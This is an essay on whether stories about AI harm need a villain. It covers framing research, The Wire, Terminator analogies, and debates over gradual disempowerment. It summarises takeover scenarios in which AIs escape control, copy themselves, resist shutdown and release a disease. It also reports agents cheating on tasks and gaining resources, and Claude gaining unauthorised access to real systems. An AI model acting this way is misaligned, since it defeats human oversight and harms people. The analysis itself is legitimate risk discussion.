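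For *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, participants from Suffolk County, New York, filled in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. Iyengar asked who had caused a problem and who ought to fix it. His book *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) extended the work to unemployment and the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret American arms sales. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (1996), he concluded that television relies on episodic reports, which lead viewers to hold individuals responsible for national problems and to overlook what political leaders did or didn't do. After thematic reports, viewers were more likely to blame society or the government.

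This finding is awkward for the screenwriter. Even if audiences do need someone to blame, Iyengar's finding, if right, means that giving them a villain also teaches them that the trouble lies with a person. Critics already make this charge against villain stories, and a stronger defence of the writers gives it more support.

But the evidence is mixed. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, point out that Iyengar's early results were in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. Their own experiment had 197 American students, most of whom read an article in favour of abolishing Social Security, the state pension. One version of the article used statistics, and two others used the story of a retiree who wanted the programme abolished. A control group read about personality genes in bees.

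The stories persuaded students more than the statistics did. But only the story about a wealthy 73-year-old chief executive worked as Iyengar's theory predicts, by making readers think that individuals should look after their own retirement. The story about the other retiree, a 65-year-old man whose memory was failing, did not work this way. Springer and Harwood had meant the executive to seem unusual for an older person and the other man to seem typical, but the students thought them equally typical, so it is hard to say what made the difference.

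Boukes (2022), in *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility*, matched the content of Dutch news about the economic crisis of 2009–2015 with repeated surveys of 3,270 people. Those who saw more episodic coverage came to blame individual citizens less, the opposite of the laboratory result. One plausible reason is that reports on a crisis tend to feature its victims, and it is difficult to blame a family for a recession after seeing how it has suffered. As Iyengar found, episodic news lowered how much people blamed politicians and thematic news raised it, though mainly among people with right-wing economic views.

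Simmons (2019) tested two versions of a report on a police shooting, one about the officer's excellent record and one about racial differences between the police department and the community. The effects of the two versions were inconclusive, but respondents' race and ideology made a clear difference to how much they blamed the officer. Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* combined 138 experiments on political framing, and its title fairly describes the field's current view of framing effects.

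Episodic stories do seem better at holding attention. *Framed for You* (2026) reports an experiment in which 395 people read an article on climate change in Africa. They had more thoughts about the article and remembered more facts from it when it was episodic, though the memory result depended partly on how the researchers measured it. This supports a weaker claim than the reply makes. Audiences may well need a person to follow, but that person can be a victim, a witness or somebody trying to fix the problem.

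### What a villain gives a writer

Writers have their own reasons for wanting villains, which have more to do with plot than psychology. Aristotle's *Poetics* describes tragedy as the imitation of an action and says that characters reveal themselves through what they choose. Incentives don't choose anything, and neither does a booster seal that engineers trust a little more after each safe flight. To turn either into a scene, a writer needs people who want something and have to decide what to give up for it.

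Stories need characters who make choices, but a story can meet that need without a villain, as Aristotle's ideal tragedy does. He preferred a hero, neither outstandingly good nor wicked, who comes to ruin through a mistake. He often used the example of *Oedipus Rex*, in which a king hunts for the man whose crime has brought a plague on his city and discovers that he is that man. His investigation finds a culprit, but nobody in the play meant to cause the plague.

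Melodrama, by contrast, puts the blame on a villain. In *The Melodramatic Imagination* (1976), the literary scholar Peter Brooks traced the form to the years around the French Revolution, when church and crown were losing the authority to tell people what was right. Melodrama made good and evil visible on stage. A villain makes an innocent person suffer, and the play can end once everyone recognises both of them for what they are. This plot can make an audience angry quickly. It also encourages people to think they understand a harm as soon as they can name the culprit.

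Harriet Beecher Stowe managed to use melodrama against an institution. In *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852), Tom's first owner, Mr Shelby, is fond of him but sells him to pay debts. His second owner promises to free him but dies before doing the paperwork, and the widow sells him. Tom then ends up with Simon Legree, who has him beaten to death. Legree is a villain in the sense that Tom might have lived without him, but the first two owners show that a kind master is no protection when the law treats a person as property. The book sold about 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year. Its later reputation suggests that readers may not notice the institution behind the villain, since English speakers still call a cruel boss a Simon Legree but don't use Shelby's name for a well-meaning one who does harm.

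When the real cause is an incentive, a villain can state it aloud. In Oliver Stone's film *Wall Street* (1987), the corporate raider Gordon Gekko tells a room of shareholders that greed is good, and the audience understands in a couple of minutes what a lecturer would need an hour to explain. Gekko also gives the hero, a young broker, somebody to admire and then turn against, and gives the film an ending, in which the broker secretly records him for investigators. That ending may leave viewers thinking that the problem has been dealt with, even though other raiders could have bid for the same companies for the same reasons.

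John Steinbeck evoked anger without a villain in *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939). A tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man who has come to knock down his house with a tractor. The driver answers that another driver would come. The farmer asks who gave the orders, and they trace them to the bank and its president, who has orders from somewhere in the East. "Maybe there's nobody to shoot," says the driver. The farmer is asking the replacement question. Steinbeck does personify the bank, which his characters call a monster that men made and can't control, but he doesn't represent it with a person the farmer could shoot. The book was the best-selling American novel of its year.

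### The Wire

*The Wire*, which HBO broadcast from 2002 to 2008, is the usual example of a popular drama about institutions, and Tufekci cites it in her essay on *Game of Thrones*. David Simon, a former crime reporter, created the series and wrote much of it with Ed Burns, a former detective and teacher. Its 60 episodes cover the drug trade and the police in Baltimore, then the port, city hall, the schools and a newspaper.

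The same problem appears in each place. Police commanders must lower crime figures, so they record robberies as lesser offences. In the fourth season, a policeman who has become a teacher hears how his school plans to raise its test scores and immediately recognises the trick. This is the pursuit of proxies that Christiano described. Simon and Burns make it dramatic by showing how going along with it or refusing harms particular people. When a police major stops pursuing the figures and quietly allows drug dealing in a few empty blocks, crime falls in his district, but he loses his career.

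The series also repeatedly shows the answer to the replacement question. The police jail the gang leader Avon Barksdale, gunmen kill his deputy, and the younger Marlo Stanfield takes over their corners and kills more freely than they did. By the final episode Stanfield is out of the business too, and other dealers have bought his connection to the suppliers. A boy whom viewers have known since he was at school now robs drug dealers, taking the place of a robber who died.

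*The Wire* still gives viewers people to blame, however. Stanfield has people murdered over small slights, and few viewers can have been sorry to see him go. Almost every episode has someone to be angry with, but the writers refuse to treat that person as the whole explanation. Even Simon used personification to describe the series. In a 2007 interview with the novelist Nick Hornby, he compared it to a Greek tragedy in which institutions take the place of the gods.

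So stories don't need a villain who accounts for the harm. Leaving one out may still reduce the audience, and *The Wire* is weaker evidence against that than its admirers suggest. About 1.1 million people watched its last episode when it first aired, compared with nearly 12 million for the end of *The Sopranos*, the same channel's drama about a gangster and his family. *The Wire*'s reputation grew later, and in 2021 critics polled by the BBC ranked it first among the television series of the century. Simon attributed the low ratings to a complicated plot, heavy slang, a poor time slot and a mostly Black cast, any of which could have mattered more than the missing villain. The complicated plot is harder to separate from the subject, because it takes many characters to show that replacing one of them changes little. Simon had about 60 hours to show this, so someone writing a two-hour film about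 AI has a much better excuse for using a villain.

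## The reply that a hostile AI is the right thing to fear

If people should fear something like Skynet, fiction about a villainous AI needs no excuse. Some of the people most worried about AI do expect a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make this case on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about a takeover for many years. They argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that systems far beyond it will very probably pursue goals, and that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if researchers build such systems with anything like current methods.

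Even so, people who hold this view have often told journalists that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*.

### What Skynet wants

In a 2018 interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, complained about articles with pictures of the Terminator. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk by making it sound ridiculous. The pseudonymous writer skluug replied on the Effective Altruism Forum with the essay *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not* (2022).

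The essay cites dialogue from the first two films, in which Skynet's motive is self-preservation, not loathing. In the first, a soldier from the future explains that the defence network "saw all people as a threat" and decided to exterminate them. In the second, Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back.

Safety researchers worry about this motive, which they call instrumental convergence. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it is less likely to succeed if somebody switches it off, so systems with very different goals could all have a reason to stop people from interfering. HAL turns on its crew for the same reason. skluug suspected that critics had mixed up *Terminator* with *The Matrix*, where a machine gives a speech calling humanity a plague.

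The essay's own case for worrying about AI is that people may build something more powerful than themselves, and that it may not share their goals. This is a plausible film plot for the same reason that it is a plausible danger. Anyone who says "it's not like *Terminator*" and then describes machines wiping out humanity will confuse listeners or make them suspect evasion.

skluug originally called such denials "fundamentally dishonest", but took that back in *followup on terminator*. What counts as "like" is subjective, and a busy official may stop listening at the first mention of a film. The follow-up also narrows the claim to extinction caused by AI with the wrong goals. Piper's preferred comparison had been the cigarette company Philip Morris, which may well be the better one for other harms.

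The objection that skluug found hardest to dismiss came from a commenter named Gavin, who argued that the films may get the motive right but spend hours on androids and gunfights that humans can win. Viewers could conclude that the danger lies in robot bodies, or that brave people with guns can deal with it. But an AI far more intelligent than humans might leave nobody to fight back. Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper on the podcast, made the same distinction in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, defending Skynet but not the androids as an introduction to the subject.

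Another commenter, Aryeh Englander, had found that people easily set aside the time travel and the androids, and that the comparison made the risk feel real to them. This is one person's experience of pitching an idea, and nobody in the discussion had tested it on an audience. The essay is right about what Skynet wants, but people who have seen the films may not remember it.

### The robot armies in *What failure looks like*

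In 2019 Dylan Matthews wrote a Vox article called "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." It was mostly about Christiano's two scenarios, the society that chases measurable proxies (Part I) and the systems that seek influence (Part II). skluug pointed out that Matthews was wrong to write that people in the film had built Skynet to slaughter people. Someone who appears to be Matthews accepted the correction in a reply under the essay and said he hadn't seen *Terminator* in a while.

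Matthews also got Part II wrong. He took "influence" to mean influence over other people, like the kind a founder needs with investors. In his version, society breaks down, and the machines that caused the breakdown remain afterwards, giving advice that some people follow.

In the comments under Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman cited the article as evidence that Christiano's phrasing "systematically misleads readers into thinking" that no robot armies take control. Shulman argued that any serious army would be robotic by the time of these scenarios, so AI systems in conflict with humans would command a force that humans could not overcome. They would seek power for roughly the same reason that living things spread: whatever tends to increase its own power and numbers becomes more common unless somebody removes it.

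Christiano agreed that Vox had made a mistake and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. He also wrote there that Part II "really is more like Terminator". But he had two reasons for not dwelling on armies. He expected failure to come before machines could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail than losing a clean war. He also thought that readers who pictured a war might believe unity and stability would save them, when these would only delay failure.

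Shulman answered that AI ends up in charge of coercive force either way, and that readers need to know this to understand where the story ends. Christiano then conceded "a miscommunication about the end state" but stood by his image of military leaders who give an order and find that it has no effect.

They disagreed more about Part I, in which people's main problem is specifying goals. Christiano doubted that robots would kill anyone in that scenario, at least early on, because developers could train systems to do whatever leads to videos that people rate as acceptable, and the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. Shulman quoted Christiano's earlier warning that an AI might get good videos by tampering with the camera. Christiano replied that most ways of tampering involve intermediate steps that a weaker AI could notice and penalise, so this protection would fail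 only late.

Yet he agreed that a robot takeover would come soon after, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the slow period before it because people could still have done something then. He admitted that an onlooker might think this period too brief to matter.

### How a diffuse failure can lead to a takeover

After the exchange with Shulman, *What failure looks like* is better read as an account of how a takeover could begin, although people often cite it as the alternative to a takeover and its opening lines support that reading. Carlini, in *machines of ruthless efficiency*, similarly connects AI risks in general, placing human extinction on the same spectrum as less extreme harms such as mass unemployment.

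Even someone who fears only Skynet may have good reason to heed warnings about gradually handing decisions to machines. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening and that four out of five takeovers would follow years of such handovers. Preventing the handovers would cut the risk to 2%, provided that the other route stayed as likely as before.

The *Terminator* films show people handing control of defense to a machine, but only for a few seconds. In the first film, a network is "trusted to run it all". In the second, Congress passes a funding bill, after which "human decisions are removed from strategic defense". A film about the committee that drafted the bill would tell part of the same story without a villain.

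It is less clear that diffuse failure must end this way. Shulman thought the stage in between was unstable, because if AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to repair the damage, and if people had lost the power to repair it, they would soon lose nearly everything else. But he could also imagine a lasting patchwork, with AI systems ruling the United States and China while Japan's stayed under human control.

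Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned whether dependence on AI systems would lead to a revolt by them. He argued that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they might police one another. He noted that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, but that this is unlikely unless they can coordinate. Wei Dai replied that many Chinese military commanders had become warlords in the early twentieth century without much coordination. Ngo later returned to the essay, found it too vague about what the failing systems would do, and lowered his confidence in it.

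*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how groups of OpenAI's agents worked together in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The agents argued, put pressure on each other and chose leaders. So AI systems can coordinate without anyone having designed them to. But Ngo doubted that systems running an economy or an army would risk it when they had so much to lose, and these agents ran neither.

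### Two takeovers told as stories

Two widely read forecasts from 2025 present an AI takeover in the form of a story. Both include a dangerous AI, but both also rely on competition to explain how it gets the chance to take over.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a scenario in which a company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, overnight on hard math problems, using an enormous number of chips. Sable has picked up goals that nobody intended, and it works out how to escape the company's control. It copies itself, earns money, recruits people who don't know whom they are working for, and eventually releases an engineered disease that makes the survivors depend on AI for treatment. It stops needing people once it has machines to replace human workers.

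One system does almost all the planning in this story. Earlier, competition leads companies to build such systems before they understand them. It also figures in the book's argument about motive, since an AI that left people alone would risk their building a rival to it. On the replacement question, stopping Sable would save everyone for the time being. Replacing Galvanic with another company would not, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think, as their title indicates, that any company using similar methods would get a similar result.

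*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, gives competition a much bigger role. An American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its AI systems to build the next. The fourth, Agent-4, turns out to have been working towards its own goals. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to stop using it, knowing that a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. The story has two endings.

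In one ending, the committee narrowly votes to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the successor gives such good advice that officials hand it more and more control of the government and the military. The American and Chinese AIs then agree on a shared replacement. Both governments believe it will keep the peace, but about a year later it kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. Researchers replace Agent-4 with systems whose reasoning they can read, and humanity survives, although a small group ends up with enormous power.

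Agent-4 is a villain by most standards, and removing it prevents the catastrophe. But Agent-4 could not have won without the race, which made a bad decision look prudent, and without a long series of handovers that officials agreed to. Until very late in the first ending, it would be hard to tell whether it is a takeover or gradual disempowerment.

Both works are persuasive writing by people who want to change policy. A story with many steps is also less probable than any one of its steps, however real the details make it feel. But both works present their plots as examples of how things could go, so a flaw in one plot is weaker evidence against the general forecast than it may seem.

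### Lone geniuses

Timothy B. Lee thinks such forecasts resemble films in a more damaging way. In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI), he starts with *The Imitation Game* (2014), in which Alan Turing and about six colleagues break German codes after a flash of insight in a bar. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and hundreds of women operated its dozens of machines. Screenwriters prefer a few characters and one decisive moment, and Lee sees the same preference in predictions that an AI will suddenly improve itself and take over the world.

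He makes three arguments against them.

- AI was already helping to build AI when he wrote in 2024, with no sudden leap. Meta had used its Llama models more than 30 times to filter or create training data for Llama 3.1. It also credited 736 people, compared with about 170 for Llama 2.
- There won't be just one superintelligence. A human loses to the best chess program, but a human with a chess program of her own has a much fairer fight, and AI companies sell separate copies of their systems to everyone.
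- People won't need to give AI broad goals. A self-driving car steers without asking permission, but the rider still chooses the destination. A science chatbot might suggest hacking another laboratory's computers, and its user would have no reason to let it.

Adam Elkus argued in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that takeover stories also leave out what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, the many ways the world resists a plan. Vladimir Putin had dictatorial power and still misjudged Ukraine, partly because the people he depended on told him what he wanted to hear. An AI without a body would depend on people even more. Elkus would rather see a black comedy in which a would-be Skynet simulates its conquest, finds that swindlers cheat it and that much of its data is fake, and gives up. He grants that friction does not decisively refute the takeover forecasts.

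Lee's first argument has held up well. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted a list of complaints about Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. One was that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks and that Amodei treated this as ordinary business. When a percentage like this rises gradually, it is hard to identify a decisive moment.

His third point has held up less well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Nobody had decided to allow this. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test had connected it to the internet. The incidents show that an AI can get access that no sensible person would have chosen to give it, though they don't show that Claude wanted power.

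A reader who commented on Lee's article pointed to the pressure to compete, which Kulveit and colleagues also stress. Once people can no longer follow an AI's reasoning, they may have to do whatever it advises or fall behind. Lee thinks a real genius can explain things to ordinary people. That may be true, but explaining takes time, and people under competitive pressure may not wait.

A hostile AI also need not be like a lone genius. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is hundreds of thousands of copies that think much faster than people do, which makes it more like Bletchley Park than like Turing. Lee is right that other people would have AI systems too, but those systems may be prone to the same failures as the one causing trouble.

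The friction Elkus describes is a serious problem for Sable, which has to trick a world that hasn't agreed to anything. It is a much smaller problem for an AI whose advice officials already follow, because they have removed the friction themselves. The objections from Hollywood are therefore strongest against a sudden takeover by a single mastermind, the kind films prefer, and fairly weak against a takeover that comes after years of delegation.

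### What researchers expect

Specialists don't agree on which of these stories is more likely. In November 2026, in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS asked a few colleagues whether the greatest danger comes from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals or from AIs that only very rarely do. RohanS was about 90% confident that in the vast majority of cases current systems try to do roughly what their developers and users intend, but still put the existential risk from the rare exceptions above 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought most of the risk came from AIs whose goals are consistently bad.

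Surveys with more respondents are older.

- Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) questioned 111 AI experts, who fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, so some of those who dismiss Skynet may never have met the argument for its motive.
- Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. More than half also thought that six other scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, among them false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality, none of which needs a hostile machine.
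- Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett (2021) came closest to testing the present dispute. They asked researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely various causes were. The options included a sudden superintelligence and both parts of Christiano's essay. No scenario stood out, and the researchers had little confidence in their answers.

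The last survey is the most useful, but it offered Part I, Part II and superintelligence as separate options. Someone who thinks Part I leads to Part II would have had trouble answering it. It also predates ChatGPT, and respondents have since had plenty of reasons to change their minds.

Companies now publish their own assessments of whether their systems might turn against people. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on a chain of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very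 unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

METR reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own account.

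Reassurance of that kind will not last if capabilities keep growing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to seize control, so a "low" risk rating depends heavily on the raters' judgement.

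## The objection that stories without villains excuse the people responsible

Even people who never expect a Skynet can object to stories about drift and incentives. When a company's product harms people, somebody approved it and somebody made money from it. A writer who attributes the harm to impersonal forces leaves them out and makes their choices look inevitable.

### The strawberry picker

In 2017 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, warned about an AI built to pick strawberries. It keeps improving itself, decides that civilisation is in the way, and turns the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) that this machine does what every technology start-up wishes it could do, which is to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly.

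His argument rests on what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. The strawberry picker lacks the insight to question whether covering the planet in fruit is a good idea, and in Chiang's view corporations lack it too. The people who run them could question what their companies do, but the market doesn't reward them for it. To get more drivers with new cars, for example, Uber persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and took the repayments straight from their earnings.

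The comparison helps explain how decent people can work for a company that behaves badly, but it explains much less about AI. Chiang accepted that the billionaires' fears were probably sincere, but thought they imagined a machine that would stop at nothing because they behaved that way themselves. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), that a resemblance is not evidence. Fusion power plants resemble stars, and nobody concludes that fusion power is therefore impossible. Alexander also pointed out that the worry began with people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that the tycoons took it up later. Some of his readers replied that Chiang was really writing about capitalism. That reading fits most of the essay, though Chiang did say that he wasn't worried about a superintelligence "waking up".

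Chiang's analogy also undermines his assumption that a truly intelligent machine would realise that the strawberry fields were a mistake. As Alexander noted, Facebook in a sense "knows" that people value their offline friendships, because everyone who works there knows it, but the company has no incentive to act on it. A superintelligent AI could likewise understand people's objections and carry on.

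Chiang did not mean to excuse executives. He wrote that corporations "don't operate autonomously", and he ended by asking the people in charge to behave better than the AIs they fear. He was more direct in a later New Yorker essay. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes that essay's main question, which is how to keep AI from becoming another McKinsey, the management consultancy. Executives who want to cut jobs can hire consultants to recommend it. Chiang worried that they would use AI in the same way, and say they were only following an algorithm that they had commissioned themselves. The Israeli officers who felt morally absolved when a machine chose the target had the same excuse.

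### Very old, very slow AIs

The novelist Charles Stross (2017) made a similar comparison that December in a keynote speech to the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. He called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". They have goals, they are legally persons, and they replace their staff much as a body replaces its cells.

Stross borrowed the idea of instrumental convergence from AI safety. A company that doesn't bring in money goes bust or gets bought, whether it sells electric cars, beer or life insurance, so all companies end up pursuing revenue. Some also try to change laws that get in their way. Together with oil companies, road builders and insurers, the car industry sustains a system in which crashes kill about 1.25 million people a year, though Stross did not think the industry was a runaway optimiser on its own.

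Stross's account is a better picture of diffuse failure than Chiang's, because the harm comes from several industries whose interests align. It also answers the replacement question, since a company can remove even its chief executive and carry on. But Stross's examples include named individuals. Ernest Marples was the British transport minister when the government closed many railway branch lines and built more roads, and he made a good deal of money from shares in a motorway construction company. Another minister might also have closed the lines, but most would not have stood to gain as much personally.

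The carmakers also did not get everything they wanted. Cars once came without seat belts or crumple zones, and Stross credits regulation with making them safer. A real paperclip maximiser would not have accepted such regulation. Stross grants that companies have several goals at once, including whatever their current bosses want, and that regulation sometimes works, although regulators often come from the industry they regulate or act too late.

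The analogy between corporations and AI fails because people do a corporation's work. Those people make it slow, and they can refuse, strike or talk to a journalist. An AI might be fast and have no such people inside it, so experience with corporations is a poor guide to controlling an AI. Calling a company a machine also makes it easy to forget that its staff could have acted differently.

### Scenarios in which nobody objects

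Academic accounts of gradual catastrophe may have the same fault. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative catastrophe and Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, and complains that the people in them hardly do anything while society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition".

Jedlička's main complaint is that both scenarios include only feedback that reinforces a change, as when companies that profit from automation lobby for more of it. He finds no feedback that dampens a change, as when people who lose their jobs vote for limits, although history has many examples. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He concedes that the machine-breakers often had little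 lasting effect. But many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled, and they may be better at organising.

A forecast can also change what it forecasts. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, whereas if enough people believe AI is about to take over society, they may stop it. Jedlička calls the extreme case a social singularity, a sudden break in the course of society that people cause because they expect superhuman AI, possibly before anyone has built it. By this reasoning, a film that makes a slow decline look unstoppable and shows no one resisting it could discourage people from resisting a real one.

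The share of decisions that humans keep depends heavily on how much they resist. In the earlier calculation, each decision gave machines 5% of whatever humans still decided, and the human share headed towards zero. If people also win back 1% of whatever the machines hold each time, the human share levels off at one sixth, where gains equal losses (1% of five sixths is the same as 5% of one sixth). If they win back 5%, it levels off at a half.

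Kulveit and colleagues published their paper the year before Jedlička's, but it contains a reply. They expect people to resist but argue that resistance will weaken as people lose influence. In the arithmetic, the rate at which people win things back would shrink along with the human share. If the rate starts at 4% and shrinks in proportion, people never win back as much as they lose, and their share falls to nothing. If it starts at 10%, the decline stops when their share reaches a half. Nobody knows the real rates, but the two papers disagree about something fairly definite.

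Besides competition, Kulveit and colleagues point to policing, because a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. Resistance can also backfire. Citizens who ask the state to protect their culture from AI-made propaganda, for example, give it great power over what they read and believe.

Kulveit and colleagues give the historical example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. The example also supports Jedlička's argument, because the industry eventually lost. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12% do now. That decline took lawsuits, taxes and smoking bans, in a country whose government still needed its citizens' votes and work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make governments need both much less. So a lot depends on whether people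 organise early enough.

Jedlička overstates the case when he says the two scenarios contain no damping feedback, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss such feedback at length to explain why it might fail. His own claims are modest. He offers no predictive model, grants that societies may have escaped earlier dangers partly by luck, and thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt interrupts them.

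### How much time there is

If timing matters this much, so does how quickly people adopt AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will be slow, as it was with electricity. Factory owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, once owners had redesigned their buildings and working methods around many small motors.

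Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and changing how a hospital or a bank works. The last step depends on staff, habits and law, and they expect it to take decades in many areas where mistakes are dangerous. This gives people many chances to refuse the technology or set conditions. Like Jedlička, they reject technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

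Self-driving cars fit this view quite well. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after the fatal crash. California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the next year. Waymo, which had a better safety record, outlasted both.

The expectation of slow adoption fits AI laboratories less well. OpenAI is quickly delegating more of its research to agents, and it can use a new model for that work without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. Slow adoption is also little protection by itself, because gradual disempowerment is slow by definition. If a government spreads forty decisions to delegate over forty years, people have more time to object, but someone still has to object.

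### Who owns the machines

Scholars who write about extinction have paid little attention to who has the power to object. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Almost none discussed the infrastructure that AI needs, who owns it, or what the big technology companies want. The papers mostly described AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. One exception, by Leggett, compared uncontrollable AI to capitalism and described a "corporate market machine" whose only goal is a return on capital.

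Bareis and colleagues are open critics of the field, and they acknowledge that their databases leave out much of the debate, which often takes place on blogs and in books. Their search terms included "rogue AI" and "human extinction", so they would have missed a paper on the political power of AI companies unless it also used such terms. The search also predates *Gradual Disempowerment*, which mentions that AI companies have an incentive to oppose regulation, and *AI 2027*, whose plot depends on a race between developers.

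Many of the 81 papers are about a machine that escapes human control. If those papers also leave out the companies, the objection applies to villain stories too. A reader worrying about what the machine wants may not ask who built it or why they rushed.

### The Company in *Alien*

Film-makers have been much more willing to blame companies. In *The Evil Corporation Trope*, Poerio (2022) looked at seven popular science fiction films in which a company plays a part in the plot, and found that the company behaved unethically in all seven. Seven films are too few to show how common such companies are, but they do suggest that corporations in popular science fiction films are rarely benevolent.

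The oldest of the seven is Ridley Scott's *Alien* (1979). The crew of a commercial spaceship, the *Nostromo*, pick up a signal on their way home. Some of them want to ignore it, but they would lose their pay under their contracts. They follow the signal to a planet, where a creature attaches itself to one man's face. Ash, the science officer, breaks quarantine to let him back onto the ship. An alien later bursts out of the man's chest and kills nearly everyone else. Ripley, the only human survivor, discovers that the crew's employer, which they call the Company, wanted the alien and considered them expendable. Ash turns out to be an android with orders to protect the alien.

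The crew destroy Ash, but by then the alien is loose and the killing goes on. Getting rid of him earlier might not have helped. The captain says the Company replaced their usual science officer with Ash two days before they left, so it could presumably have found another Ash.

*Alien* makes the crew's incentives clear. Nobody has to be greedy or stupid for the ship to land, because the contract makes it too expensive to refuse. But the film shows little of the Company's incentives, so it replaces one culprit with a larger one, the Company. Scott doesn't show who gave the order or whether anyone argued against it, and Ripley can only guess that the weapons division wanted the alien. We can't tell whether a rival company would have done the same.

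Poerio observes that these films usually give the company a face, such as an executive or an agent like Ash, so that the hero has a person to fight. Paul Verhoeven's *RoboCop* (1987) makes a joke of this. Dick Jones, a senior executive, wants to sell police robots that don't work properly, and he supplies a gang with weapons because more crime will mean more demand. By shooting Jones, RoboCop rescues the head of the company, who had earlier watched one of the robots kill an employee and worried mainly about the product. Jones is as cartoonish as any villain, but viewers can see what he stood to gain, and that the company survives with the same incentive in place for the next executive.

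A story with a corporate villain helps readers understand incentives when it shows why an ordinary person in the same job would probably have done much the same, as with the Uber engineers who switched off the emergency brake. Otherwise, it only replaces one culprit with another. Even so, blaming the Company in *Alien* is more useful than blaming the alien, because governments can fine or regulate a company.

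### Harm that nobody intended

The replacement question helps find what would have prevented a harm, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. Steinbeck's tractor driver is right that another driver would take his job. This is a poor excuse, though, because every driver could use it, and then nobody would be responsible for knocking down any of the houses.

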